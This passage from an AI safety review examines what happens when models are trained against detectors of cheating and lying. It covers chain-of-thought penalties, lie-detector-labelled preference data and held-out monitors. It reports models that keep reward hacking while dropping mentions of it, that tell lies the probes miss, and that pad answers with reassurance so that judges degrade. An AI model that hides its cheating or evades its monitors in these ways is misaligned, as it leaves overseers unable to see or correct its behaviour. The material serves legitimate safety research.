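$$\Delta\theta \propto (r - \lambda d)\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(z \mid x) + \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x, z)\right]$$

The penalty multiplies both gradients. Suppose the coding agent mentions in its final message that it read the answer from the test file, and the detector flags the message. The first gradient makes the reasoning behind that message less likely. An agent is less likely to mention the file in its message if the file never comes up in its reasoning, so training comes to favour reasoning that leaves the file out. Drori and colleagues call this conditional feedback spillover.

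The second gradient makes the flagged message less likely. The same parameters also produce the reasoning, so learning to write safe-looking messages may generalize to writing safe-looking text everywhere. This is parametric feedback spillover, an instance of the inner-product rule in which the two cases are the message and the reasoning from the same run.

Each route by which a penalty on the output can reach the reasoning has its own remedy. Reward targeting removes the penalty from the gradient that trains the reasoning, leaving only the task reward. The mind and face method uses one model to write the reasoning and another to write the output, so that changing the output model can't alter the reasoning model. Neither remedy is complete alone, because reward targeting leaves the parameters shared, and with two models the penalty can still reach the reasoning model through its reward.

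#### The test settings

Drori and colleagues tried this in three settings with small Qwen models and averaged the results over ten runs. In each setting, they used a check to penalize the output and applied the same check to the reasoning only to measure the effect.

| Task | What the penalty covered | Effect on the reasoning | With both remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submit an answer to a checking script | Mentioning the script, or describing reading its code | Fewer mentions, though the model still nearly always submitted the right answer | No spillover, high training reward |
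| Answer a question accompanied by a hint | Mentioning the hint | Far fewer mentions, though the model still took its answer from the hint | Mentions preserved, training reward close to zero |
| Factor the derivative of a polynomial | Writing out the expanded derivative | The expanded derivative disappeared | Mostly restored, same training reward |

The first two settings provide better evidence of concealment. The researchers had randomized the correct answers, so the model could succeed reliably only by reading the script or using the hint. When it kept succeeding but stopped mentioning these methods, it must still have been using them.

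A reader pointed out, and the researchers accepted, that the polynomial task is different because the penalized behaviour was writing the expanded derivative. Once the model no longer wrote it anywhere, the behaviour was gone. The experiment still shows that an output penalty can change how a model reasons. The researchers had given the model examples of a method that avoids the expansion, and it didn't use that method before training.

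In two settings, the remedies improved monitoring with little or no harm to training. In the hint task, either remedy alone kept the mentions but lowered the training reward, and using both made training nearly useless. A developer would need to test how much the remedies impair training on a given task before adopting them.

In an earlier experiment by the same group, a judge model penalized a small Qwen model for talking about reading the checking code in a puzzle that it couldn't solve honestly. The model's pass rate was 11 percentage points lower than without the penalty. A single run four times as long suggests that some of this gap came from stopping training early. In that run, the pass rate rose to 87 per cent, compared with an average of 82.6 per cent in the shorter runs, while the penalty fell to almost nothing. In most of the penalized attempts, the model read the code and stated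 in the same turn that it couldn't read it.

#### Spread that removes the wrong thing

Under the shared-feature hypothesis, a penalty on one case is useful because it spreads to others, but in these experiments the spread is harmful. The output and the reasoning appear to share a tendency to mention the cheat, and the penalty weakens that tendency in both places. The model still reads the answer from the file, so the developer has lost a second signature, one that was never in the training signal, without reducing the misbehaviour.

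Whether penalizing text about cheating also removes the cheating depends on how much the model's representations of the text and the act overlap. Strong overlap between two pieces of text that mention cheating does not guarantee removal. The model's representation of a sentence such as "I will read the answer from the test file" includes features for describing the plan and perhaps for wanting to carry it out. If training can lower the penalty by changing only the description features, it need not change the rest. Another detector that reads text can miss the remaining cheating, because spillover from the penalty can remove its signal too.

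Other kinds of training can also weaken the connection between a model's reasoning and its behaviour. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists pressure from detectors, accidental leakage of the reasoning into grading, as in Google's case, and having one model write both reasoning and output. It adds a fourth cause, a reward that doesn't accurately specify the intended task. So keeping every detector away from the reasoning doesn't necessarily keep it informative about the model's behaviour.

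### Reasoning that the model needs

Shah and Farquhar (2026), writing for Google DeepMind's safety team in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, argue for optimism on the grounds that some misbehaviour is too hard to carry out without writing the reasoning down. They accept that models often leave out what influenced them, but say this tends to happen on easy tasks, where models don't need the reasoning to reach the answer. They argue that many of the most worrying kinds of misbehaviour would need a lot of difficult reasoning, so the relevant information should have to appear in the text.

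Standard architectures can't carry out long sequences of reasoning without writing them down, so the argument depends on how long a sequence can be before a model has to do so. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) defines opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation a model can do without interpretable intermediate steps. The paper gives upper bounds on this depth for Google's Gemma 3 models and an automated method for bounding it in other networks. A low bound limits how much planning the model could do silently, though whether a task counts as hard or easy depends on that depth.

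Adding necessity to the earlier calculation changes its result. Let $V$ be the reward that a cheat loses if the agent doesn't write out its plan. The average reward becomes

$$J = p\left[m\,(g - \lambda) + (1-m)(g - V)\right]$$

Mentions now become rarer among cheats only if $\lambda$ is greater than $V$, meaning that the penalty exceeds the value of the writing. If both $\lambda$ and $V$ are greater than $g$, a cheat gets less reward than honest work whether or not the agent mentions it, and cheating falls whatever the value of $m$. With $g = 0.5$, $V = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.8$, cheating falls while the remaining cheats become more likely to include a mention. A penalty could therefore remove the misbehaviour and leave the signature intact when the model needs to write out its plan.

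#### Tests of the argument

*When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons et al., 2025) tested whether models can evade monitoring when they need their reasoning to complete a task. According to Bürger and colleagues, detectors did perfectly or almost perfectly in those experiments. Google's Argon model fits the same pattern. According to Mowshowitz's account of the safety report, Argon can often defeat monitoring of its reasoning when it has an incentive to, but it then does worse on hard tasks.

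Bürger and colleagues object that "necessary" can mean several things. They distinguish four levels:

- At level 0, the model may be able to give the answer without any written reasoning.
- At level 1, it needs the reasoning to reach the answer, but not necessarily to process the thing the detector is looking for.
- At level 2, it can't process that thing separately from the reasoning.
- At level 3, it has to devote some minimum number of consecutive steps mainly to that thing.

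The levels differ greatly for a coding agent, which may need pages of reasoning to understand a problem but very little to decide to cheat by returning the expected outputs. This would be level 1, because the reasoning is necessary but need not contain the cheat. A scheme that takes many steps to work out could be level 3. In the calculation above, $V$ has to be the value of writing the incriminating part, not the value of writing reasoning in general.

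To test the lower levels, Bürger and colleagues gave models difficult classification tasks, including diagnosing thyroid conditions from patient records. They sampled large numbers of answers with and without one item in the record, such as the patient's sex. If $p_1$ is the rate of correct answers with the item and $p_0$ the rate without it, then at least a fraction

$$R = \frac{p_1 - p_0}{p_1}$$

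of the correct answers must have depended on the item. A rise from 40 to 50 per cent, for example, gives $R = 0.2$. A judge model then checked how often the reasoning used the item. To make sure that the reasoning was necessary, they counted only cases in which the model had less than a 1 per cent chance of giving the correct answer without it.

In Qwen3-8B, the patient's sex influenced at least 19 per cent of the correct thyroid diagnoses, and a clinical item labelled "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24 per cent. The model almost never used either one in its reasoning. Without the reasoning it could hardly ever give those diagnoses, so it can't have decided first and invented reasons afterwards.

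A second experiment tested whether the items had bypassed the reasoning. The researchers held fixed the reasoning that the model had written without the item, and inserted the item just as the model settled on its answer. This produced only about 7 per cent of the full effect for the patient's sex and 14 per cent for the thyroxine item. Most of the influence must have acted while the model was reasoning, without appearing in the text, which puts these failures at level 2.

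The results weaken the simple version of the necessity argument more than its main application. A patient's sex can tilt many small judgements without the model ever reasoning about it, whereas a model carrying out a complicated plan to deceive a test system must keep track of the plan. Bürger and colleagues expect reasoning to become monitorable at level 3 if enough steps are required, except in models whose reasoning is illegible, that can closely control what they write, or that have been under direct optimization pressure. A penalty on the reasoning is direct optimization pressure, so their hypothesis gives little reassurance to a developer who wants to train against the reasoning. Their experiments tested only harmless influences, without a penalty, on models of at most 31 billion parameters.

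Harder tasks don't necessarily make reasoning easier to monitor. When *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, monitorability improved significantly less with hard problems than with easy or medium ones. Monitorability also fell as logic puzzles grew larger. These results could be consistent with the necessity argument if hard tasks force more information into the text without making it easy for a detector to find, especially when a weak model is struggling.

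The exceptions may also matter more for newer models. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro was unusually good at controlling its written reasoning on a benchmark that didn't yet exist when Google released the model. TNW (2026) reported that the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor's when the model tried to evade oversight. A model with such control can more easily change its wording without changing what it does. This reduces $V$ in the calculation and leaves more silent cheats for training to select.

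### Keeping the reasoning readable

Shah and Farquhar note that the argument only establishes that the necessary information is somewhere in the text, not that it is readable. They attribute the current readability to pretraining, which gives models a strong habit of thinking in ordinary language. A penalty could weaken this habit even if the model continued to write out every step it needed.

Training a model to write readably has a similar drawback. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) considers counting written reasoning as transparent only if it looks like reasonably clear natural language. Developers would then have an incentive to train the reasoning to look like clean English. A model can easily meet that standard by clearly describing something it didn't do, so the training could make the reasoning less faithful, or make a loss of faithfulness harder to notice.

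In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) instead train the connection between the reasoning and the output. Their objective increases the mutual information between the two, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Reasoning that fits honest and dishonest programs equally well would score low, however harmless it looked. In three models with degraded reasoning, this training recovered most or all of the lost monitorability. In models whose reasoning had not been degraded, both probes and detectors that read the reasoning predicted unsafe behaviour better after the training.

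Unlike a penalty on mentions, this objective doesn't reward the coding agent for leaving its plan out. It doesn't discourage cheating either, since an open plan followed by the matching cheat would score well. Mutual information also doesn't require a connection that a person could read, so the method still relies on the model's tendency to write in ordinary language. A developer could use it to keep the signature attached to the behaviour, but would need something else to change the behaviour.

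## Lie detectors used to label training data

A developer can use a lie detector to label the examples that train a reward model, rather than including the detector in the reward itself. Chris Cundy and Adam Gleave of FAR.AI tested this in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*. They used the same kind of probe throughout and varied the training method, the share of lies the probe caught and the KL penalty, so their results show how much depends on the training rather than the detector.

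### From a probe to a reward

Their dataset, DolusChat, contains 65,000 synthetic conversations. In each one, an AI assistant has been given some background facts, at least one of them awkward, and a user asks about it. For example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. Every conversation comes with an honest answer and a deceptive one, meaning an answer that the background facts directly contradict. The experiment has four steps:

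1. The researchers train a linear probe on 5 per cent of the pairs. It reads the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, at the last token of an answer. They choose its threshold to get the catch rate they want.
2. The probe scores the answers in another 90 per cent of the pairs. Flagged answers go to an expensive labeller who prefers the truth, and the rest go to a cheap labeller who prefers lies. Both labellers are simulated. An uncaught lie gets a reward of 2, an honest answer 1 and a caught lie −1.
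3. A random draw weighted by these rewards decides which answer in each pair counts as preferred. An uncaught lie beats the truth 73 per cent of the time, and a caught lie 12 per cent.
4. The model first learns to imitate the preferred answers, which produces the reference model. It then trains on the preferences either off-policy with DPO, using the fixed pairs, or on-policy with GRPO, using new answers that a reward model scores.

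GPT-4o then judges the trained model's answers to the remaining 5 per cent of the prompts.

Cundy (2025) explains in *Peril and Potentials of Training with Lie Detectors* that the detector affects the model only through the preference data. The reward model can still pass on the detector's blind spots, because it is trained on labels that rank some lies above the truth.

If the detector caught the model's lies at a constant rate $c$, a lie would earn an average reward of $2 - 3c$, which is less than the reward of 1 for an honest answer when $c$ is above one third. But an uncaught lie always earns more than the truth, so the policy with the highest reward tells only lies the detector misses.

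### Honest and deceptive outcomes

With GRPO, how often the trained models lied changed abruptly with the detector's catch rate, the share of lies it caught. When the detector caught fewer than about 70 to 75 per cent of lies, over 85 per cent of the trained models' answers were deceptive. At high catch rates, the models were mostly honest. One model trained at a catch rate of 57 per cent lied in 93 per cent of its answers. Another, trained at 95 per cent, lied in 8 per cent, down from about 22 per cent in the original model.

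The threshold's position is less certain than its existence. Cundy and Gleave put it nearer 60 per cent in one comparison, while FAR.AI's summary, *Avoiding AI Deception*, describes deception falling from 45 per cent to as little as 7 per cent once the detector catches more than 75 per cent of lies.

At a catch rate of 57 per cent, lies like those in the dataset would earn only 0.29 on average, much less than the truth. The model lied anyway because nearly all its lies scored below the detector's threshold. The detector's misses were therefore systematic, and training had exploited them.

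Many of those lies still scored well above honest answers. A lower threshold would have caught them but caused more false alarms. Training had apparently lowered the scores only about as far as the reward required, so the probe remained somewhat useful even against a model that had learned to evade it.

Training with DPO on the same pairs produced much more honest models. At realistic catch rates, they lied in fewer than 25 per cent of their answers, and lying increased gradually as the catch rate fell. At the lowest catch rates, they could lie in up to 65 per cent of their answers, according to *Avoiding AI Deception*.

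A developer might use such a detector partly to reduce the cost of labelling. If the detector catches 80 per cent of lies and has a 1 per cent false alarm rate, labelling the whole dataset takes about 54,600 expert labels. The same number of random checks would cover 46 per cent of the answers. A lie would then earn an average reward of 0.64, less than an honest answer, and the checks wouldn't rely on a signature that the model could drop. Random checks work much less well when lies are rare. Cundy and Gleave give an example with 10 per cent lies and a cheaper detector, in which the same number of expert labels would cover only 15 per cent of answers if used for random checks. Lying would earn more than honesty under those checks, but less at the detector's average catch rate of 80 per cent.

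### Why repeated attempts matter

Cundy and Gleave attribute the difference between the two methods mainly to exploration. With GRPO, the model answers each prompt eight times and gets direct feedback on which lies get past the detector. DPO has only one honest answer and one lie for each prompt, which makes it hard for the model to learn why the lie succeeded or failed.

Suppose the eight answers are four honest ones, three caught lies and one uncaught lie, and the reward model scores them correctly. The average reward is 0.375. The uncaught lie is 1.625 above average and each honest answer is only 0.625 above, so the update reinforces the uncaught lie most. Later in training, all eight answers might be lies, six caught and two uncaught. The model then learns only how uncaught lies differ from caught ones.

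A fixed preference pair never contrasts a caught lie with an uncaught lie on the same prompt. If a caught lie is rejected in favour of an honest answer, DPO makes the whole lie less likely, including its false content and whatever the detector picked up. Training can still contrast caught and uncaught lies across different prompts, but those lies also differ in subject and question.

The DPO results partly support this explanation. A model that ignored the detector and lied as often as lies were labelled as preferred would lie steadily more as the catch rate fell. The DPO models came much closer to this pattern than the GRPO models, which suggests that they had learned how often lies were preferred but not how to tailor them to the detector.

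Cundy and Gleave did not measure which features caught and uncaught lies share, so applying the shared-feature hypothesis to their result is an inference. In the toy model, comparing a caught lie with the truth weakens both the shared feature and the caught lie's private one, while comparing lies with each other changes only their private features because the shared feature cancels out. Exploration would then favour concealment because it lets training separate the signature from the lying.

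Other explanations are possible. GRPO scores new answers with a reward model, which can combine what it has learned from all the prompts, while DPO trains on the pairs without one. DPO may also learn less from the same preferences, whether or not a detector is involved. Cundy and Gleave note that it usually does somewhat worse than GRPO, though not by this much. An experiment with several fixed lies for each prompt could help distinguish between these explanations.

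### The KL penalty and the reward model

When the lie detector caught about 70 per cent of lies, the results of GRPO training depended largely on the KL penalty coefficient $\beta$. Deception fell towards zero as Cundy and Gleave raised $\beta$. When they set it below 0.05, about 90 per cent of the answers were lies the detector missed, and at the lowest values the answers collapsed into a repetitive template. When the detector caught about 90 per cent of lies, $\beta$ mattered much less.

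The KL penalty helps here because the reference model is fairly honest. If the reward model were perfect and training ran until it found the best policy, the odds of an uncaught lie against an honest answer would be

$$\frac{\pi^*(\text{uncaught lie})}{\pi^*(\text{honest})} = e^{1/\beta}\;\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{uncaught lie})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{honest})}$$

The 1 in the exponent is the extra reward for an uncaught lie. Training could multiply the odds by about 7 with $\beta = 0.5$, and by about 22,000 with the study's default of 0.1, enough to make even quite rare lies dominant.

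The catch rate affects this formula only through the reference model. At the default $\beta$, the best policy is therefore deceptive even when the detector catches 95 per cent of lies. The trained models were honest, so either the reward model was inaccurate or training stopped well short of the optimum.

Cundy and Gleave favour the first explanation. At a catch rate of 95 per cent, only about 2,900 of the 58,500 training pairs contain an uncaught lie, compared with 17,600 at 70 per cent. That may be too few for the reward model to learn what distinguishes them. To test this, the researchers trained another reward model on the actual reward values, which directly indicate whether the detector caught a lie. It recognized about 55 per cent of uncaught lies at a catch rate of 70 per cent, about 35 per cent at 88, and almost none near 100. With this reward model, GRPO needed a catch rate of about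 75 per cent, instead of 60, to produce honest models.

They doubt that this is the whole explanation, because lying rose from about 25 to 90 per cent as the catch rate fell from 88 to 70 per cent, a much larger change than the reward model's improvement. But the explanation still implies that some of the honesty depended on the reward model's limitations. A developer who improved the reward model without improving the detector could end up with a more deceptive policy.

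### The trend with model size

Larger models could make this problem better or worse, since both their probes and reward models should improve. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) repeated the on-policy experiment with Llama models from 1 to 405 billion parameters and Qwen models from 0.6 to 32 billion. They adjusted the KL penalty during training so that every model moved about equally far from its reference model.

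At a catch rate of 99 per cent, undetected deception fell from 34 per cent of answers in the smallest Llama model to 14 per cent in the largest. The trend was robust at catch rates of at least 80 per cent in Llama and noisier in Qwen. The largest model had only one training run, and each evaluation used 200 prompts. A lie counted as undetected if the probe scored it below 0.999, even if the labelling had used a lower threshold and might have flagged it.

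The new study also used a stricter judge, which counts misleading omissions as deception. For one 8-billion-parameter model trained at a catch rate of 70 per cent, the stricter judge classed 74 per cent of answers as deceptive, compared with 57.5 per cent for the older judge. A human reviewed the 33 disagreements and agreed with the stricter judge on 28. Many of the disputed answers played down or avoided the awkward fact instead of denying it. Before training, the two rates were closer, at 30 and 23.5 per cent, so training had widened the gap. The 2025 results may therefore understate how deceptive some models became.

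Under the stricter judge, that model's deception rate rose from 30 to 47 per cent when the model imitated the preferred answers, and then to 74 per cent during reinforcement learning. Exploration therefore accounted for only part of the increase.

### Whether larger models separate lies more cleanly

Hollinsworth and colleagues write in their summary of the study that larger models represent honest and deceptive answers more distinctly, and that this makes lies easier to detect. The probes in the 2025 study did become somewhat more accurate with scale, with the AUC rising from 0.981 at 1 billion parameters to 0.995 at 70 billion.

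However, cleaner separation between lies and honest answers can't directly explain why deception falls at a fixed catch rate. At a catch rate of 99 per cent, 1 per cent of lies go uncaught however good the probe is. A better probe has fewer false alarms, but in the standard protocol a false alarm only sends an honest answer to the expensive labeller, who gives it the same reward. Cleaner separation therefore saves money, which lets a developer afford a higher catch rate. To reduce deception at the same catch rate, it would have to change which lies the detector misses, for example by making the remaining ones harder for the reward model to recognize.

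A simpler explanation is that larger models start out more honest. Before any of this training, the smallest models gave deceptive answers about 80 per cent of the time, partly because they made up facts, while the largest did so less than 20 per cent of the time. The small models may have improved more than the large ones. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that the reference model's deception and the reward model's preference for uncaught lies predicted the final result about equally well in most experiments. At catch rates up to 80 per cent, larger reward models preferred uncaught lies more strongly, a concern raised in the 2025 study, but the greater honesty of the larger reference models offset this. The analysis is observational, so some other effect of size could account for both predictors.

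Other work also casts doubt on a general improvement in separation. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, trained probes on Google's Gemma 3 models and found an AUC of at least 0.998 at every size from 1 to 27 billion parameters, which leaves almost no room for improvement. The models' representations of different kinds of deception became less alike as the models grew. At 4 billion parameters, a probe trained on deceptive role-play had an AUC of 0.85 for answers that contradicted the model's own beliefs. At 27 billion, the AUC was 0.22, which means the probe usually ranked honest answers as more deceptive. With less similar representations, a penalty on one kind of lie would also carry over less to other kinds, although Kumar didn't train any model against a probe.

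In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) prompted 31 open models to lie and found that detection was better in the more capable ones. When they instead trained 13 models to conceal a belief that was visible in their chain of thought, the median balanced accuracy of detectors that read activations or output probabilities fell from 0.81–0.85 to 0.50–0.65, where 0.5 is chance. This matters for detector-guided training because the lies that remain after it are also a product of training.

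### Detectors moved to other data

Most developers won't have thousands of labelled lies from the exact task they want to train on. Hollinsworth and colleagues therefore trained new probes on two other datasets and used them to label DolusChat. At high catch rates, the resulting models were about as honest as before, but the new probes flagged many more honest answers. At a catch rate of 90 per cent, the original probe flagged 0.3 per cent of honest answers in Llama and 1.9 per cent in Qwen. The new probes flagged 3.7 to 14 per cent in Llama and 43 to 67 per cent in Qwen.

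The probe also did poorly on text from a different source. When the researchers trained it on other models' answers and applied it to the 8-billion-parameter model's own, it flagged more than half of the honest answers at high catch rates. Training the probe on the model's own answers mostly solved this, but may not be enough for new kinds of lie. Anthropic trained detectors on models' own lies and got an AUC of 0.95 on familiar kinds, but only about 0.70 to 0.75 on others.

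When experts review every flagged answer, false alarms mainly waste their time. A less expensive version of the protocol skips the review and rejects all flagged answers, so honest answers that are wrongly flagged also lose reward. Cundy and Gleave saw deception rise again in this version at catch rates above 90 per cent, and suggested that the reward model might be learning about the detector from the false alarms. Hollinsworth and colleagues did not reproduce this rise, even when the probe flagged about half of all honest answers. They suggest that clearly honest answers may still have earned more reward than ambiguous ones, but did not test this.

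The catch rate may not carry over either. To collect lies from the models being trained, Hollinsworth and colleagues usually instructed them to deceive, but 4 to 9 per cent of the lies came without instruction. The probes separated instructed lies from honest answers almost perfectly, but flagged only 9 per cent of the spontaneous lies in the 8-billion-parameter model and 2 per cent in the 70-billion one. These lies were subtle, and some disclosed the awkward fact almost as plainly as the honest answer did, so the low rates don't necessarily mean the probes failed. Still, a detector with a nominal catch rate of 99 per cent could miss most of the lies that a model tells without being instructed to.

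### Changes in text and changes in activations

In both studies, the probe runs on the original model's activations, even for answers the trained model wrote. The main results therefore show changes in what the trained model writes, such as a move from flat denials to evasive half-truths, but not changes in how it represents its own lies.

This arrangement also removes a reason for the representation drift that Wong and colleagues saw. Neither the labels nor the reward depend on the trained model's activations, so a shift in them would not increase the reward. The activations could still change as a side effect of the model learning to write different answers.

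Hollinsworth and colleagues checked whether using the original model's activations for lie detection had made their results look better than they were. They trained new probes on the activations of the trained 8- and 70-billion-parameter Llama models and found the same rates of undetected deception, within the variation between runs. Lies that passed the old probe were therefore no easier to catch with a probe fitted to the model that wrote them. But a new probe adapts to any change in the activations, so this comparison can't show whether the old probe would have failed on the trained models' activations.

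## How to test whether a behaviour is gone or only hidden

Suppose a developer penalises two coding agents for rewriting tests until the detector flags nothing in either. One agent has stopped cheating, but the other stores the expected answers in 40 runs out of 100. The developer needs another measurement to tell them apart.

Two agents that have stopped cheating can also differ. One may have lost the tendency to cheat, while the other may still have a tendency that its latest training suppresses and further training could bring back. Both count as removal for now, but the difference matters later because developers keep training their models and outside users fine-tune those with open weights.

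### Counting cheats without the detector

The clearest evidence comes from counting uncaught cheats with a method not used in training. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) counts a response as a hack if it earns its reward only while the loophole exists. When a mathematics problem came with a leaked answer, the researchers replaced that answer with a wrong one and checked whether the model failed. This works even if the model's written reasoning hides where the answer came from. For the coding agent, a developer could change an expected output in the visible tests to a wrong value. A program that stores the answers will return that value, which a program that solves the task would almost never do.

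A low rate of misbehaviour is a good sign only if the model can still do the task. He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, trained two models to follow planted hints on multiple-choice questions, then compared ways of suppressing this behaviour. Among questions the model answered correctly without a hint, they measured how often it switched to the planted answer when the hint was added. One method, which directly lowers the probability of the cheating answers, cut this rate in Qwen3-4B from 71.9 to 0.6 per cent. But the model then got only 0.7 per cent of the hinted questions right, so it had mostly lost the ability to answer them. The original models already followed 20 to 26 per cent of the hints, so the natural baseline isn't zero.

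Wong and colleagues allow for such damage in their definition of failure. They class a model as reward hacking if its hacks outnumber its correct solutions or if it solves less than half as many problems as the original model. They then test the model with the loophole disabled and compare it with a model that never had a loophole in training.

Direct counts also provide some of the better evidence that a penalty can spread. *Countdown-Code* penalised detected hacking in its arithmetic puzzles, then counted cheating on ordinary programming problems. As the penalty increased, cheating fell from 38 to 15 per cent on one set and from 14 to 3 per cent on another. Cheats on such problems include hard-coding answers, so penalising file tampering seems to have reduced something close to the uncaught cheat in the running example. However, nothing in training rewarded hard-coding. The penalty may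 also have stopped a habit from growing rather than removed an established one, since the same training without a penalty raised cheating in the puzzles to 96 per cent.

A direct count also lets a developer calculate the detector's current catch rate, which may change for reasons other than disguise. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) compares an ordinary model with versions that had received extra training in good character, after reinforcement learning that encouraged all of them to hack. On one benchmark, three monitors caught a smaller share of the character-trained models' hacks, probably because these models hacked on tasks where hacks are harder to catch.

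Rare cheating is hard to rule out by counting. If a developer sees no cheats in $n$ independent runs, the true rate is below about $3/n$ with 95 per cent confidence, so 300 clean runs still allow a rate of about one in a hundred. The toy model's cheating rate under a very large penalty was one in 450, and ruling out that rate takes about 1,350 clean runs. A count also covers only the loopholes someone has thought of and the prompts someone has tried.

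### Detectors kept out of training

For cheats that nobody can count directly, a developer can use a held-out detector. If it flags a share $f$ of all runs, catches a share $c$ of cheats and wrongly flags a share $q$ of honest runs, the estimated share of cheats is

$$\frac{f - q}{c - q}$$

The developer usually knows $c$ and $q$ only from before training, so if training against one detector also lowers the held-out detector's catch rate, the estimate comes out too low. In Wong and colleagues' study, the three held-out judges lost about a third of their accuracy on hacks in this way.

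Aether Research, an AI safety research group, studied this problem in July 2026 by training Qwen3-8B against one detector at a time and tracking the others. The model wrote short programs and earned the task reward by passing a public test, which it could do by hard-coding the answers. The total reward was 1 for passing, minus the detector's suspicion score (between 0 and 1) times a penalty weight. Many runs used a weight of 1. Others used 0.5 or raised the weight gradually from 0 to 1, because the researchers wanted some hacking to study.

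Four of the six detectors were language-model judges. Haiku 3 was the weak judge, with an AUC of 0.90 on example hacks, and Deepseek-chat was the strong one, with 0.99. Each judge had two versions, one that read only the output and one that also read the chain of thought. The other two detectors were linear probes, one trained on human-written hacks and honest solutions to the same problems, and the other on different data. As in the lie-detector experiments, the probes used the original model's activations, so any loss of accuracy came from changes in what the trained model wrote.

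#### Evaded and degraded detectors

Aether distinguishes two ways in which a detector can fail. A detector is evaded if hacks get lower suspicion scores than before, so that a threshold set before training would miss more of them. It is degraded if it has become worse at separating hacks from honest work. The researchers measure the separation by

$$d' = \frac{\mu_{\text{hack}} - \mu_{\text{honest}}}{\sigma}, \qquad \text{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

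where each $\mu$ is an average suspicion score, $\sigma$ is the spread of the scores and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The second equation assumes that both groups of scores follow bell curves of equal width.

Suppose a judge gives hacks a score of about 0.9 and honest work about 0.1, and the developer flags everything above 0.7. If training lowers the hacks to 0.5 and leaves honest work at 0.1, the judge flags nothing, but a new threshold of 0.3 would still catch nearly every hack. The hacks evade the judge, but its ability to tell them from honest work has not degraded. If training instead raises honest work to 0.9 and leaves the hacks at 0.9, the judge flags both, so its flags no longer distinguish them. The developer needs some runs with known labels to tell which of these has happened or to choose the new threshold.

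#### What happened to the held-out detectors

In some runs, training against one detector weakened others. Training against a probe degraded all the judges quite strongly, perhaps more than it degraded the other probe, and training against the weak judge degraded the probes. Most detectors also got slightly worse in control runs with no detector in the reward, probably because the model's text changed as it hacked more. The researchers subtracted this loss from their comparisons.

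Training against the strong judge seemed to make most of the other detectors better at telling hacks from honest work, but some of this apparent benefit may come from weak penalties. The strong judge was very hard to evade, and the model began hacking against it only when the penalty was very low. Aether measured degradation only in runs where hacking had exceeded 10 per cent at some point, so its results for the strong judge came mostly from runs where the model had little pressure to disguise its hacks.

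One run shows how a detector can degrade without being evaded. A model training against the weak judge that read both reasoning and output began to fill its answers with repetitive reassurance, even when its code was honest. The weak judges stopped rating any hacks as suspicious. The strong judge that read the same material still rated the hacks as suspicious, but it also gave that rating to much of the honest work. Its $d'$ fell from 3.75 to 1.25, which corresponds to a drop in AUC from 0.996 to 0.810. Both probes scored everything the model wrote as suspicious, so they could no longer separate hacks from honest work.

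Across runs, the detectors' suspicion scores for hacks tended to fall together, more so than their ability to tell hacks from honest work. If this holds up, many evaded detectors would remain useful with a new threshold. The researchers are unsure how seriously to take this result because they trained one model in one environment a few dozen times, many comparisons have wide error bars, and they can't explain why a held-out detector sometimes degraded more than the one in the reward. Before the experiments, they couldn't have predicted whether probes and judges would weaken or strengthen each other.

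The study gives stronger evidence that a held-out detector can fail than of how often this will happen. Since detectors tended to degrade gradually, checking them several times during a run gives a better chance of noticing the decline. But if a developer stops or changes runs based on a held-out detector's results, they are selecting models that pass it, and the detector gradually stops being held out.

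### A new classifier trained afterwards

A developer can also fit a fresh classifier to the finished model. The classic demonstration is a fairness study by Elazar and Goldberg (2018), *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, which aimed to remove information about an author's race, gender or age from a network's internal representation of a tweet. They trained a network on an unrelated task, such as predicting whether a tweet mentions another user. At the same time, they trained a classifier to predict the author's race from the representation, and the network learned to make that classifier fail.

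The classifier's accuracy fell to around chance (50 per cent), so the information appeared to be gone. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the network and trained a new classifier of the same design on its representations. When the network's task was predicting mentions, the new classifier identified race with 63.1 per cent accuracy, compared with 71.5 per cent for a network trained without an opposing classifier. About 60 per cent of the original advantage over chance had survived. Larger classifiers, heavier penalties and groups of up to five classifiers all helped in some settings, but none removed the information completely. They concluded that the score of the classifier used in training can't be trusted and has to be checked with an independently trained one.

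Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, applied the same check to a small language model, Gemma-3-1B. They used DPO to train it to prefer the less toxic of two answers, as judged by either a text classifier or probes. Toxic answers fell from 23 per cent to between 11 and 15 per cent. New probes fitted afterwards had an AUC of 0.93 after training with one probe, 0.99 after training with ten, and 0.77 after training with the text classifier. Training with probes therefore reduced the performance of later probes less than training with the classifier did. The researchers ran each condition only once and describe the results as noisy.

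A new classifier's success means something different for misbehaviour than for demographic information. Elazar and Goldberg wanted the network not to represent race at all, but a developer who wants an agent to stop cheating has no reason to want it unable to recognise cheating. An honest agent may well represent the difference between cheating and honest work clearly. A high AUC therefore shows that a detector could still work on this model, but not that the model still cheats.

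The classifier also needs examples of cheating, which are hard to get in practice. If the agent has stopped cheating, the developer has to use examples from other models, and if it is hiding its cheating, someone has to find and label the examples first.

### How fast the behaviour returns

If a tendency is only suppressed, a little further training may bring it back. Most of the evidence comes from unlearning, in which developers try to remove specific knowledge from a trained model. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) describes models that scored 0 per cent on facts they had supposedly forgotten. After fine-tuning on a tenth of those facts, accuracy on the rest exceeded 60 per cent in the worst case. Even fine-tuning on harmless data restored some of the knowledge in most of the models, and *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports the same problem.

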